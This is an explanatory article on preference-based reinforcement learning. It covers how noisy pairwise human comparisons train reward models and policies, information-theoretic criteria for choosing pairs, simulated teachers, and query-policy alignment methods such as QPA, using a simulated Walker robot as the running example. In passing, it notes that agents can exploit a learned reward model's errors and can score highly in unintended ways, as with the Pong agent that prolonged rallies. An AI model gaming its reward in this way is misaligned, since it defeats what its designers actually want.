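# Choosing which trajectory pairs people compare, and updating a policy from their noisy answers

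## How a policy learns from comparisons of trajectories

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from people's judgements about which of two stretches of its behaviour is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores every moment of behaviour, and the agent improves its score by trial and error. Such formulas are hard to write for many tasks that people can easily judge, and agents often reach a high score in ways the designer didn't want. Preference-based methods replace the formula with comparisons, in which a person watches two clips and picks the better one. Many researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses that name for a wider family of methods that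 also includes learning from numerical scores, corrections and comments in plain language.

One comparison provides little information, takes a person a few seconds, and is sometimes wrong. The agent may practise for millions of steps while people answer only a few hundred questions. How well it learns therefore depends heavily on which pairs people see and how strongly their answers change the agent.

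### A robot that has to learn to walk

The Walker is a simulated robot with a torso and two legs that meet at one joint. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained it without showing it any reward. Paid contractors watched pairs of clips, each about a second and a half long, and pressed a key for left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". They were told to prefer the clip in which the joint moved further to the right or, if the two were roughly tied, the one in which it was higher. An answer took three to five seconds on average, so the 700 answers used to train one robot took at most an hour.

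A *state* describes the robot at one instant, here the angles and speeds of its joints. An *action* is what the robot does next, here the torques its motors apply. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one run of the policy, and a *segment* is a short stretch of it. *Reward* is the number given to a single step, and *return* is the sum of rewards over a trajectory or segment.

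Most algorithms for training a policy maximise a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues used γ = 0.995 for their robots, so a reward 200 steps away counted for about 37% of an immediate one. To compare clips, they added up the rewards without discounting them.

Suppose the Walker's true reward at each step is the distance in metres that its centre moves to the right. A segment's return is then the distance the centre moves to the right over the whole segment.

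### From a return gap to an answer

People do not always pick the segment with the higher return, least of all when the two are close. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which shares its form with the rating system used in chess, turns this into a formula. If the two segments have returns R1 and R2, then

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R1 − R2)))

| Return gap, R1 − R2 | P(first preferred) | The same, if 10% of answers are random |
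|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.545 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.934 |

A Walker that gets one metre further than the other is preferred in 73% of comparisons, while one that gets only 20 centimetres further is preferred just over half the time.

The *link function* turns the gap into a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic curve, but other curves also work. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) uses the cumulative normal curve, which has a similar S shape but approaches certainty faster. The right-hand column of the table shows an adjustment by Christiano and colleagues, who assumed that the person answers one question in ten at random. Under the plain logistic curve, the probability of an error approaches zero as the gap grows, whereas a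 real person sometimes presses the wrong key even on an obvious pair.

The formula depends only on the difference between R1 and R2, which limits what any number of labels can reveal. Adding the same bonus to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it leaves every predicted answer unchanged. Labels can therefore show that one clip is better than another, but not that either is good. The bonus can still do harm later if episodes vary in length. For example, if an episode ends when the robot falls, a positive bonus per step gives the robot a reason to stay up and a negative one gives it a reason to fall early, though no comparison supports either. Christiano and colleagues ran episodes of fixed length, mainly because ending an episode at a fall reveals information about the task, but fixed lengths also make the bonus harmless.

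The scale of the reward is a matter of convention too, because it depends on how noisy one assumes the raters to be. A more general version of the model multiplies the gap by a constant β:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R1 − R2)))

At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the rater stops making errors. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone cannot determine both β and the scale of the rewards. Setting β = 1 defines one unit of reward as the gap at which the rater picks the better clip 73% of the time. If people watching the Walker pick the clip with a one-metre lead 98% of the time, the fitted reward will be about four units per metre. More reliable raters would give a larger number for the same task. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread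 before training the policy on them.

### Once round the loop

Training starts with a Walker that twitches and falls because its policy is random. The designer records some trajectories, cuts segments out of them and pairs the segments. A person labels the pairs, and an algorithm uses the labels to change the policy. The changed policy generates new trajectories, and the process repeats.

People can only compare what the policy has done, so the policy determines which questions they are asked next. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for these methods, that a random policy at the start of training reaches few states and does nothing coherent, so a teacher can convey little of use. A subtler problem can arise later. If the first labels happen to favour Walkers that lunge forward before they fall, the policy learns to lunge, the next pairs show one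 lunge against another, and nobody is ever asked about a cautious first step.

Collecting all the labels at the beginning works badly. When Christiano and colleagues tried it, the learned reward captured only part of the task, because the policy moved on to situations that the early pairs had not covered. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. For the robot tasks, they normally collected a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy and the rest during training, at a decreasing rate that had halved after two million steps.

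### Two uses for a label

Most systems use labels to fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts the reward people would assign to each step. The model adds up its predictions over each segment, and the link function converts the difference between the two totals into a probability for the observed answer. Fitting minimises the sum of −log(probability) over all labels. If the model gives the first segment a 73% chance of being picked, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks it and 1.31 if they pick the other. When the predicted totals differ by 8 and the person picks the lower-scoring segment, the penalty under the plain logistic curve is about 8, enough for one accidental answer to distort the fit. The 10% allowance for random answers caps the penalty at 3.0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the predicted rewards, with a limit on how far each update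 can go.

The alternative is to update the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. Wilson and colleagues did this by assuming that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the trajectory closer to what that policy would have done. They used each answer to update a probability distribution over the policy's parameters, and used reward only in the final evaluation. In language-model training, direct methods usually raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

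Kaufmann and colleagues observe that researchers hardly used direct methods for a long time, until work on language models revived them. They see several advantages in learning a reward model first. Engineers can fit it with standard supervised learning and test it separately from the policy. It can also score behaviour that nobody has labelled. This may be the largest advantage for the Walker, where a model trained on 700 answers supplies rewards for millions of steps. The drawback is that the reward model is a second network with its own errors, which the policy may learn to exploit.

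### From ranked demonstrations to asynchronous training

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two groups working independently in 2011. Cheng and colleagues ranked the actions available in a given state. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, ranked whole runs. They had in mind swarms of small robots, where the goal is set for the swarm as a whole and no one can say what reward a single robot should get. Their robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and an algorithm estimated from the rankings how good any policy would be. The robot then searched for a new policy that scored well on the estimate and differed from those already shown. In a simulated maze, it reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's rankings without the learned estimate.

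*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose each new run to show the expert by how much the expert's answer was expected to help. The expert only had to say whether the new run was better than the best so far. On two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, the policy did as well after about 15 answers as one learned from an expert's own demonstration. Wilson and colleagues used shorter trajectories, most of them 10 or 20 steps long, and started both trajectories in a pair from the same state. On the car problem, 50 chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but on two of their four tasks, choosing the questions made little difference.

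These were small policies on small problems. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks, training them to control robots with dozens of moving parts and to play Atari games. The policy trained on the current predicted reward while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model was refitted to the answers received so far. These three processes ran at the same time, so the agent never had to wait for a person. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time, because a person can judge a clip much faster than a whole run.

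With 700 labels, the policies performed nearly as well in all eight robot tasks as policies trained on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Depending on the task, labels from people were between half as useful and just as useful as perfectly accurate ones. The system also learned to make a one-legged robot do repeated backflips, a task for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour.

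### Simulated teachers

The 2011 and 2012 experiments all used a program in place of the expert, and much of the later evidence also comes from programs. Such a program, called a *simulated teacher*, has access to the true reward, adds it up over each segment and returns an answer immediately.

Computing the answers from a known reward saves researchers from collecting new human labels for every experiment. Each policy generates its own pairs, so labels gathered for one method are of little use in testing another, and every repetition of an experiment needs a fresh set. Ten repetitions on the Walker at 700 labels each would take people six to ten hours to answer, for one method on one task. A known reward also lets researchers measure exactly how good the final policy is, which they cannot do when the goal is defined only by a person's judgment.

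Because a teacher that never errs makes the test too easy, Lee and colleagues built several imperfect ones. One samples its answers from the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others skip pairs in which both segments are poor, declare ties when the returns are close, or give more weight to the end of a clip. The two leading methods of the time did well when the labels were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) reports the same sensitivity in a task where a robot arm presses a button. An existing method succeeded in 16% of attempts with 10% of labels wrong and in 2% with 15% wrong, while training on the true reward reached 100%. The paper's own method, which starts from a rough hand-written reward, reached 99% and 46% at the same two error rates. The teacher's error rate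 can therefore change which methods look usable. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts Lee and colleagues' teacher models to test robustness.

All of these teachers assume that, behind the noise, the person wants exactly what the reward function measures. The Walker's instructions do not quite fit this assumption, because they tell people to compare distance first and use height only to break near-ties, a rule that a sum of rewards over steps can only approximate. Christiano and colleagues also had to delete a penalty on large torques from the robots' reward functions, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. The mismatch sometimes helps, as when contractors who judged a four-legged robot by whether it stood upright trained it better than the perfect teacher did. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025),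 a study with ten reinforcement learning practitioners, counts answers that contradict the true reward as mistakes, which is reasonable only if that reward measures what the practitioners want.

People also differ from programs in more mundane ways. In the 2017 experiments, one robot's progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. On most of the Atari games, human labels often performed only about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this was due to labelling errors, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that concentrated the answers on a narrow range of situations. None of Lee's standard teachers reproduces the disagreement or the bursts.

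It is still hard to say how much this matters, because direct checks are scarce. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review of the literature from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors. The existing checks are fairly reassuring on average. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores across seven datasets of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Scores fell further on the two Walker datasets, on one of them from 108.1 to 90.8. Kharyal and colleagues also found only a small gap between human and simulated feedback, though their eight participants rated single clips instead of comparing two.

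In both studies, however, people judged behaviour recorded in advance, so their errors could not steer the policy towards worse questions. Cao and colleagues instead had five volunteers make 400 comparisons while the policy was training on a window-opening task, and their method learned faster than the existing one. But the screen showed each clip's true return above the animation as a "soft reference", so the volunteers were not relying on the animation alone.

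## How much one noisy answer can tell

A person's answer to a pair can be hard to predict for two reasons. Two Walkers may get equally far, so even someone who knew the rater's reward exactly could only guess which clip the rater will pick. Or the rater may clearly prefer one clip, but the designer doesn't know which because nobody has asked about that kind of behaviour before. More labels help the designer learn the reward, but they don't make the rater less random. A pair is therefore worth asking about only if some of the doubt about the answer comes from not knowing the reward.

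### Bits in an answer and bits about the reward

*Entropy* measures how hard an answer is to predict. If the rater picks the first clip with probability p, the entropy of the answer in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of an answer is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 when the answer is certain. One comparison therefore gives at most one bit of information. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, give this as the reason these methods need so many labels. If raters can only answer left or right, 700 answers about the Walker carry at most 700 bits, the size of about 88 characters of plain text. Singling out one of 1,000 candidate rewards takes at least ten answers, even if the rater never errs and every pair splits the remaining candidates in half.

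*Mutual information* is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about the reward. Computing it directly is laborious, because it means working out a new belief about the reward for every possible answer to every possible pair. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used an equivalent form that needs only the current belief:

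mutual information = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the reward were known

The entropy of the answer includes both the rater's randomness and the designer's uncertainty about the reward. If the designer knew the reward, only the entropy from the rater's randomness would remain. Subtracting that from the total leaves the part that labels can remove. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) splits uncertainty the same way for questions to experts about cause and effect.

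Suppose only two reward functions, A and B, are possible, and the designer thinks they are equally likely. Each implies a probability that the rater will pick the first clip.

| Prediction of A | Prediction of B | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the reward were known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
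| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In three of these rows, the designer considers both answers equally likely, so the answer has a full bit of entropy. The designer learns nothing from it when both rewards predict 0.5, and about half a bit when they predict 0.1 and 0.9. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for the second case, since one answer moves the designer's belief from 50:50 to 90:10 and lowers the entropy of that belief from 1 bit to 0.47. The two calculations agree in general because mutual information is symmetric. As *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) puts it, a question reduces uncertainty about the answer and about the preferences by the same number of bits.

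Asking a second person about the 0.1-and-0.9 pair adds only 0.21 bits. The second answer usually agrees with the first, and when it disagrees, the designer is back at 50:50.

A neural reward model can represent endless possible rewards, so Zhou and Biyik sample plausible ones and apply the same subtraction. If four sampled models give the first clip a 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% chance of being preferred, the average prediction is 55%, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits. The entropies of the four separate predictions average 0.70 bits, so the answer provides about 0.29 bits of information on average.

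Choosing pairs by the entropy of the answer alone works poorly. Houlsby and colleagues point to demonstrations in which such methods keep asking about the cases with the noisiest answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyzes the extreme case of a rater who ignores the difference between two options and answers at random. The answer then has maximum entropy but carries no information about the reward, even if one option is far better. An even split among raters can therefore mean either that two clips are equally good or that people failed to see the difference.

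Careless answers also reduce the maximum information a label can carry. If raters answer one question in ten at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, no reward function can predict a choice with more than 95% confidence. A label then carries at most 0.71 bits, however well the designer chooses the pair.

### Why the best gap is not zero

Mutual information depends on what the designer already believes. *Fisher information* is more local. It measures how well a label, on average, distinguishes the true value of an unknown number from nearby values. For a simple reward model, it takes a few lines to derive.

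If a segment's return is a weighted sum of features, such as metres travelled and average height, then the return gap between two segments is w·x, where w is the list of unknown weights and x is the first segment's features minus the second's. The Bradley–Terry model converts this gap into the probability p that the rater picks the first segment.

Let y be 1 if the rater picks the first segment and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the probability of the observed answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the weights is (y − p) x. An answer that the model predicted well hardly moves the estimate, while a surprising one moves it a long way. Fisher information is the average of this slope times itself, (y − p)² x xᵀ, where x xᵀ is the table of products of every feature difference with every other. The average of (y − p)² is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is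 p(1 − p). So one label contributes

I = p(1 − p) x xᵀ

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Contributions from independent labels add up, and with many labels the inverse of the total approximates the squared error of the fitted weights. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) conclude from the two factors that the sides of a pair should differ a lot in their features, but the answer should not be nearly certain in advance. For example, we learn little about how good either player is from a chess game between a world champion and a beginner.

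These two demands conflict, because a larger difference usually makes the answer more predictable. With a single feature, we can calculate the best balance. Suppose the reward is w per metre and one Walker leads by x metres, so the return gap is g = wx. The information about w is p(1 − p)x², or p(1 − p)g²/w². It is largest when g·tanh(g/2) = 2, at a gap of about 2.4. At that gap, raters pick the Walker in front 92% of the time.

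| Return gap | P(better side picked) | Information about the gap itself | Information about the weight, w = 1 | The same, if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.248 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.420 | 0.269 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.076 | 0.439 | 0.248 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.283 | 0.065 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.004 |

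When two Walkers finish level, a rater's choice is a coin flip whatever the weight w on each metre, so the answer gives no information about w. When one leads by 2.4 metres, the share of raters who still pick the wrong clip depends strongly on w, so counting their mistakes measures it well. A hundred labels on such pairs estimate a true weight of 1 with a standard error of about 0.15. If the Walkers finish only 20 centimetres apart, the standard error from a hundred labels is about 1.0, as large as the weight itself.

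The last column shows how much this changes when some raters press keys at random. At large gaps, all the information comes from rare surprising answers, and most of those are now random key presses. The best gap falls to about 2, where raters pick the better side 84% of the time, and a gap of 4 loses more than three quarters of its value. If raters are careless, it's safer to choose pairs that are too close than too far apart.

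The designer can't simply look for leads of 2.4 metres, because the best lead depends on the unknown weight. If a metre is worth 4 units, the best lead is 60 centimetres. The same problem arises in other experiments, and statisticians call a design that is best for one assumed value *locally optimal*. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) contrasts this with fitting a straight line, where the best places to measure are the two ends of the available range, whatever the slope. With yes-or-no outcomes, the best points are inside the range if it is wide enough.

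*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) finds that, when ranking players, the closest opponents are the most informative and the information falls exponentially as the difference in skill grows. This seems to contradict the argument above, but in that setting each player has a separate unknown skill, and no feature links one player to another. A bigger mismatch therefore only makes the result more predictable, as in the table's third column. In the Walker example, a bigger lead also gives more metres over which to measure the value of one metre. A neural reward model probably lies between these cases, since it generalises from one clip to another but not through a short list of fixed features.

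When there are several features, a coin-flip pair can be very informative, and it is useless only if the clips are alike. Suppose one Walker gets three metres further, the other stays much more upright, and the rater is torn. The return gap is zero but the feature difference x is large, so the label provides a lot of information about how the rater trades distance against posture. Along the direction of x, the information is a quarter of the squared feature difference, and it keeps growing as the differences in distance and posture grow together.

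A single label gives information only about the direction in which its two trajectories differ. If the two Walkers in every pair are at the same height, no number of labels can show how much people value height. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) make this precise in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They prove that the error of the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, but their measure of error counts each direction only to the extent that the compared pairs cover it.

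### How many people it takes to settle one pair

Sometimes the designer wants a verdict on one particular pair, for example to check a reward model's prediction. The obvious method is to collect repeat labels from n people and take the majority. If each person independently picks the better side with probability p, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

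P(the better side fails to win a majority) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

This is at most 5% when n is at least ln 20 / (2(p − ½)²), or about 1.5 / (p − ½)².

| P(one person picks the better side) | Return gap under Bradley–Terry | Labels that suffice by Hoeffding's inequality | Labels needed by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 600 | about 270 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 24 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 10 | 3 |

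Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and summing the binomial probabilities exactly shows that fewer than half as many labels are enough. Either way, halving a small return gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. At four seconds an answer, 600 labels take 40 minutes and use most of the Walker's budget of 700, to establish only which of two clips was better by 20 centimetres. Cleverer analysis of the same answers doesn't help much. Xing proves that any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 81 labels when p is 0.55.

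The calculation assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent. One person who answers the same question ten times will probably repeat the first answer, so the other nine labels add little information. Shared misperceptions are worse. If a camera angle makes the slower Walker look faster and only 45% of people pick the better clip, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The designer also has to fix the number of labels in advance, because stopping as soon as one clip has a clear lead raises the chance of error above 5%.

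Training rarely requires being sure which trajectory in any one pair is better. A reward model learns from labels on many pairs, so correct answers on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one.

### Three aims for the same label

So far we have measured a label's worth by how much it tells us about the reward, but the goal of training a Walker is good performance. Houlsby and colleagues acknowledge that performance is the final objective for most learners, but they prefer to measure information because performance is often very hard to compute in advance and the eventual use may be unknown. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they would ideally choose pairs by the expected *value* of the information, meaning how much the answer would improve the outcome, but left this to future work.

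Which information is useful depends on the designer's goal. In the linear model, a policy's expected return is w·μ, where μ lists the average total of each feature over the policy's trajectories. A designer who wants an accurate reward everywhere has to know w in every direction. Finding the best policy only requires knowing which of the plausible candidates has the highest w·μ, so the weight on any feature whose average total is the same for all of them doesn't matter. To improve the current policy a little, it's enough to know w along the directions in which small changes to the policy can shift μ.

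Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference between the first two aims in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. A robot has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Walls limit its movement, and only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only has to ask about the apple and the corn. Learning the whole reward would take four questions.

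They built a method on this idea, which finds the two candidate policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and chooses the question whose answer would be most informative about that difference. In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated short clips of its behaviour. After 20 ratings, the learned policy's return was 2.4 units below that of a policy trained on the true reward. The shortfall was 11.8 with random questions and 13.3 with questions chosen for their information about the whole reward. The method's reward model was accurate where it mattered for choosing a policy, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

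The evidence from comparisons is weaker. Across eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, the method learned faster on average. It was clearly better on a one-legged hopper, about as good as the alternatives on the Walker, and worse than random choice on a running robot called HalfCheetah. It also took about four times as much computing time. Part of the gain seems to have come from a better pool of clips, since the method usually did worse when it could not draw clips from its candidate policies.

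Accuracy on the labelled pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward earns at least 0.1 less expected reward than the best policy, however many labels the designer collects. This happens because an action that appeared in few comparisons can have a high estimate by luck. In the same problem, a policy that lowers the estimates for such actions gets steadily closer to the best policy as labels are added.

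Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to finding the best policy as the target, because a reward model can identify the best of three responses and still be unable to order the other two. They want the model to predict the preferred side of every pair. They would therefore skip a pair whose estimated gap is uncertain in size but certainly positive, and label a pair whose gap is known more precisely but could still have either sign. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. By their analysis, ignoring constants and logarithms, labelling every pair equally precisely takes about 10,000 labels, while concentrating on the pair with the small gap takes about 200.

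But that doubtful pair matters least to someone who only wants good behaviour, because choosing the wrong side lowers the return by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun's aim makes sense when the goal is the reward model itself, or when the model will later train policies nobody has thought of yet. For one robot with one task, pursuing it would use half the labels on a distinction that hardly affects the return.

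Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a language model extremely slowly. This happens when the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce get nearly equal rewards, which makes the training objective almost flat around that policy. They show that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the reward's variance over the policy's own outputs. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a learned reward with higher variance sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did.

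Razin and colleagues studied finished reward models, not the choice of pairs, but their measure, the variance in reward, is half the average squared difference in reward between two outputs drawn independently from the current policy. The useful labels for the next update are therefore probably those that train the reward model to distinguish between the policy's own trajectories.

A small example shows how much the aims can differ. Suppose the Walker now shuffles along without falling, and the designer has narrowed the best gait down to running or hopping. Three questions about the rater's taste are open, and their answers are independent. For each question, the return gap is equally likely to be +2.2 or −2.2, so the probability that the rater prefers the first trajectory is either 0.9 or 0.1. The table gives the expected information from one label, in bits.

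| Pair | Accurate reward everywhere | Finding the best policy | Improving the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling backwards or falling forwards | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Running or hopping | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Shuffling with longer steps or with quicker steps | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

All three pairs are equally good for learning the whole reward. Comparing running with hopping bears directly on which policy is best, but doesn't indicate what a shuffling Walker should change next. Comparing two shuffles helps only with that next change. The two falls are worth labelling only if the reward model must be accurate for behaviour that neither the current policy nor the best one produces.

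In practice, the zeros in the table would not be exactly zero, because real questions share features. A rater who prefers longer shuffling steps may like speed, which would also favour running. The table also makes the last column look better than it should, because a Walker that always follows the best small improvement can become very good at shuffling and never start to run.

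## Drawing pairs from the current policy or from past experience

People have to compare clips of shuffling to help a shuffling Walker make its next small improvement. The designer can get these clips by running the current policy to record new trajectories, or by searching the trajectories that the agent has stored since training began.

Many agents keep such a store, called a *replay buffer*, because their learning algorithm can use the same experience many times. Such algorithms are *off-policy*, meaning they can train on data from earlier versions of the policy. On-policy algorithms, such as those Christiano and colleagues used, discard old data after each update. The clips are therefore always fairly recent, but the algorithms need far more interaction with the environment.

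Drawing pairs from new runs requires more interaction with the environment. In a common benchmark setup, a Walker run lasts 1,000 steps and a simulated teacher labels ten pairs after every 20,000 steps. If each of the 20 segments in those pairs came from its own new run, every labelling session would take another 20,000 steps, doubling the interaction for as long as labelling continues. The policy can train on those steps too, but on a real robot they take time and wear out parts. Cutting several segments from each run takes fewer steps but makes the segments more alike.

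Stored clips need no extra interaction, but many show behaviour that the agent has abandoned. Suppose the Walker fell over in the first 50 of 100 stored runs and shuffled in the last 50. About three quarters of random pairs would then include at least one fall. A rater who prefers the shuffle to the fall only confirms what the policy already does.

### How old clips waste labels

The concern about old clips goes back to Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They set out to explain why elaborate methods for choosing informative pairs often did little better than random choice. They attributed this to *query-policy misalignment*, where a query is a pair sent to the rater. Labels on the chosen pairs may improve the reward model overall, but much of the improvement concerns behaviour that the current policy no longer produces.

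They illustrated this with a point moving across a flat map from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10). The point could move up to one unit along each axis per step, and its true reward was the negative of its distance from the goal. A simulated teacher labelled only eight pairs of five-step segments, one pair at a time. The agent learned with PEBBLE, a widely used off-policy method from the group behind B-Pref. The first pair was random, and the experiment compared three ways of choosing the rest: at random from the stored segments, by disagreement between reward models, and from the latest runs.

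Segments chosen at random or by disagreement between reward models typically lay outside the region that the policy was visiting at the time. This is not surprising for disagreement, since reward models trained on the same labels tend to differ most where they have few labels. The agent learned much better from labels on its latest runs. Its learned reward did not match the true reward, but it penalised detours more strictly.

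An experiment with eight labels on a toy map is weak evidence, so Hu and colleagues also checked three robot tasks. Each time PEBBLE chose segments, they calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in them, and the likelihood was low. Restricting the choice to recent runs raised it substantially. With the rest of PEBBLE unchanged, this restriction also improved the robots' returns considerably.

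A short calculation shows why accuracy near the current policy matters. Off-policy methods usually train a *Q-function*, or *critic*, which estimates the discounted return that will follow an action. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the policy visits, and α the average error made in fitting the Q-function to that learned reward. The reward error contributes ε at the present step, at most γε at the next, γ²ε after that, and so on. Adding these up gives

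average error of the Q-function ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

With γ = 0.99, a reward error of ε = 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the estimated return. Labels on the current policy's behaviour reduce ε directly, but labels on behaviour the policy no longer produces reduce it only if the reward model generalises well.

However, the bound averages the reward model's error over the policy's current behavior, and a policy improves by taking some actions more often than it does now. If the policy takes an action 1% of the time, an error of one unit in that action's reward adds only 0.01 to ε. A reward model that is accurate on average for the current policy may therefore still be badly wrong about the action that would improve the policy.

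### Recent runs for labelling and for training

Hu and colleagues' remedy, query-policy alignment (QPA), draws pairs from the most recent stored runs, without collecting extra ones. PEBBLE normally chooses from the 100 most recent runs. QPA cuts this pool to ten for most tasks and picks segments from it at random. On the Walker, all ten come from the 20 runs since the previous labelling session, so they are close to on-policy.

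The policy's own training needs a similar correction. After 200 runs, an algorithm that samples evenly from the replay buffer takes only 5% of its training data from the last ten. The reward model would then be most accurate on behaviour that the Q-function rarely trains on. QPA uses *hybrid replay*, which takes half of each training batch from the recent runs and half from the whole buffer, raising the recent share to 52.5% in this example. Taking the whole batch from the full buffer gave worse results, while raising the share drawn from the recent pool from 50% to 80% made little difference.

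The table gives final returns, or success rates for the drawer task, averaged over five training runs. SURF, another method built on PEBBLE, uses the reward model's confident predictions as extra labels.

| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking, 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker walking, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker walking, 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
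| HalfCheetah-style robot running, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot walking, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm opening a drawer, 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

QPA leads in every row, and its lead over PEBBLE on the Walker is large. The drawer result is much weaker evidence, because the success rates of all three preference-based methods had standard deviations above 40 percentage points across training runs. QPA also cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips with the same label. When Hu and colleagues added the components one at a time, recent pairs helped, and combining them with hybrid replay was essential for the full result. The shorter clips helped on most tasks.

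The pool can also be too small. With only five runs, the two trajectories in a pair are more likely to look alike. A pool of 50 again includes behaviour from noticeably different policies, and it brought no improvement on the running four-legged robot. Ten runs was a reasonable compromise for locomotion, but the manipulation tasks used 30 or 60.

In a small test where two people gave 100 labels on a running robot, QPA again learned more efficiently than PEBBLE. The robot also ran more naturally than one trained on the simulated teacher's labels, which depended only on forward speed and would rank a robot sliding on its back above one standing still. However, the two people were the paper's authors, and they could skip pairs they found hard to judge.

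### Likelihood instead of age

Age is a crude measure of relevance. A policy can change a great deal in ten runs, and an old run may still resemble what the robot does today. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, therefore score each stored trajectory by the likelihood of its actions under the current policy π:

O(τ) = log π(a₀ | s₀) + log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + log π(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1})

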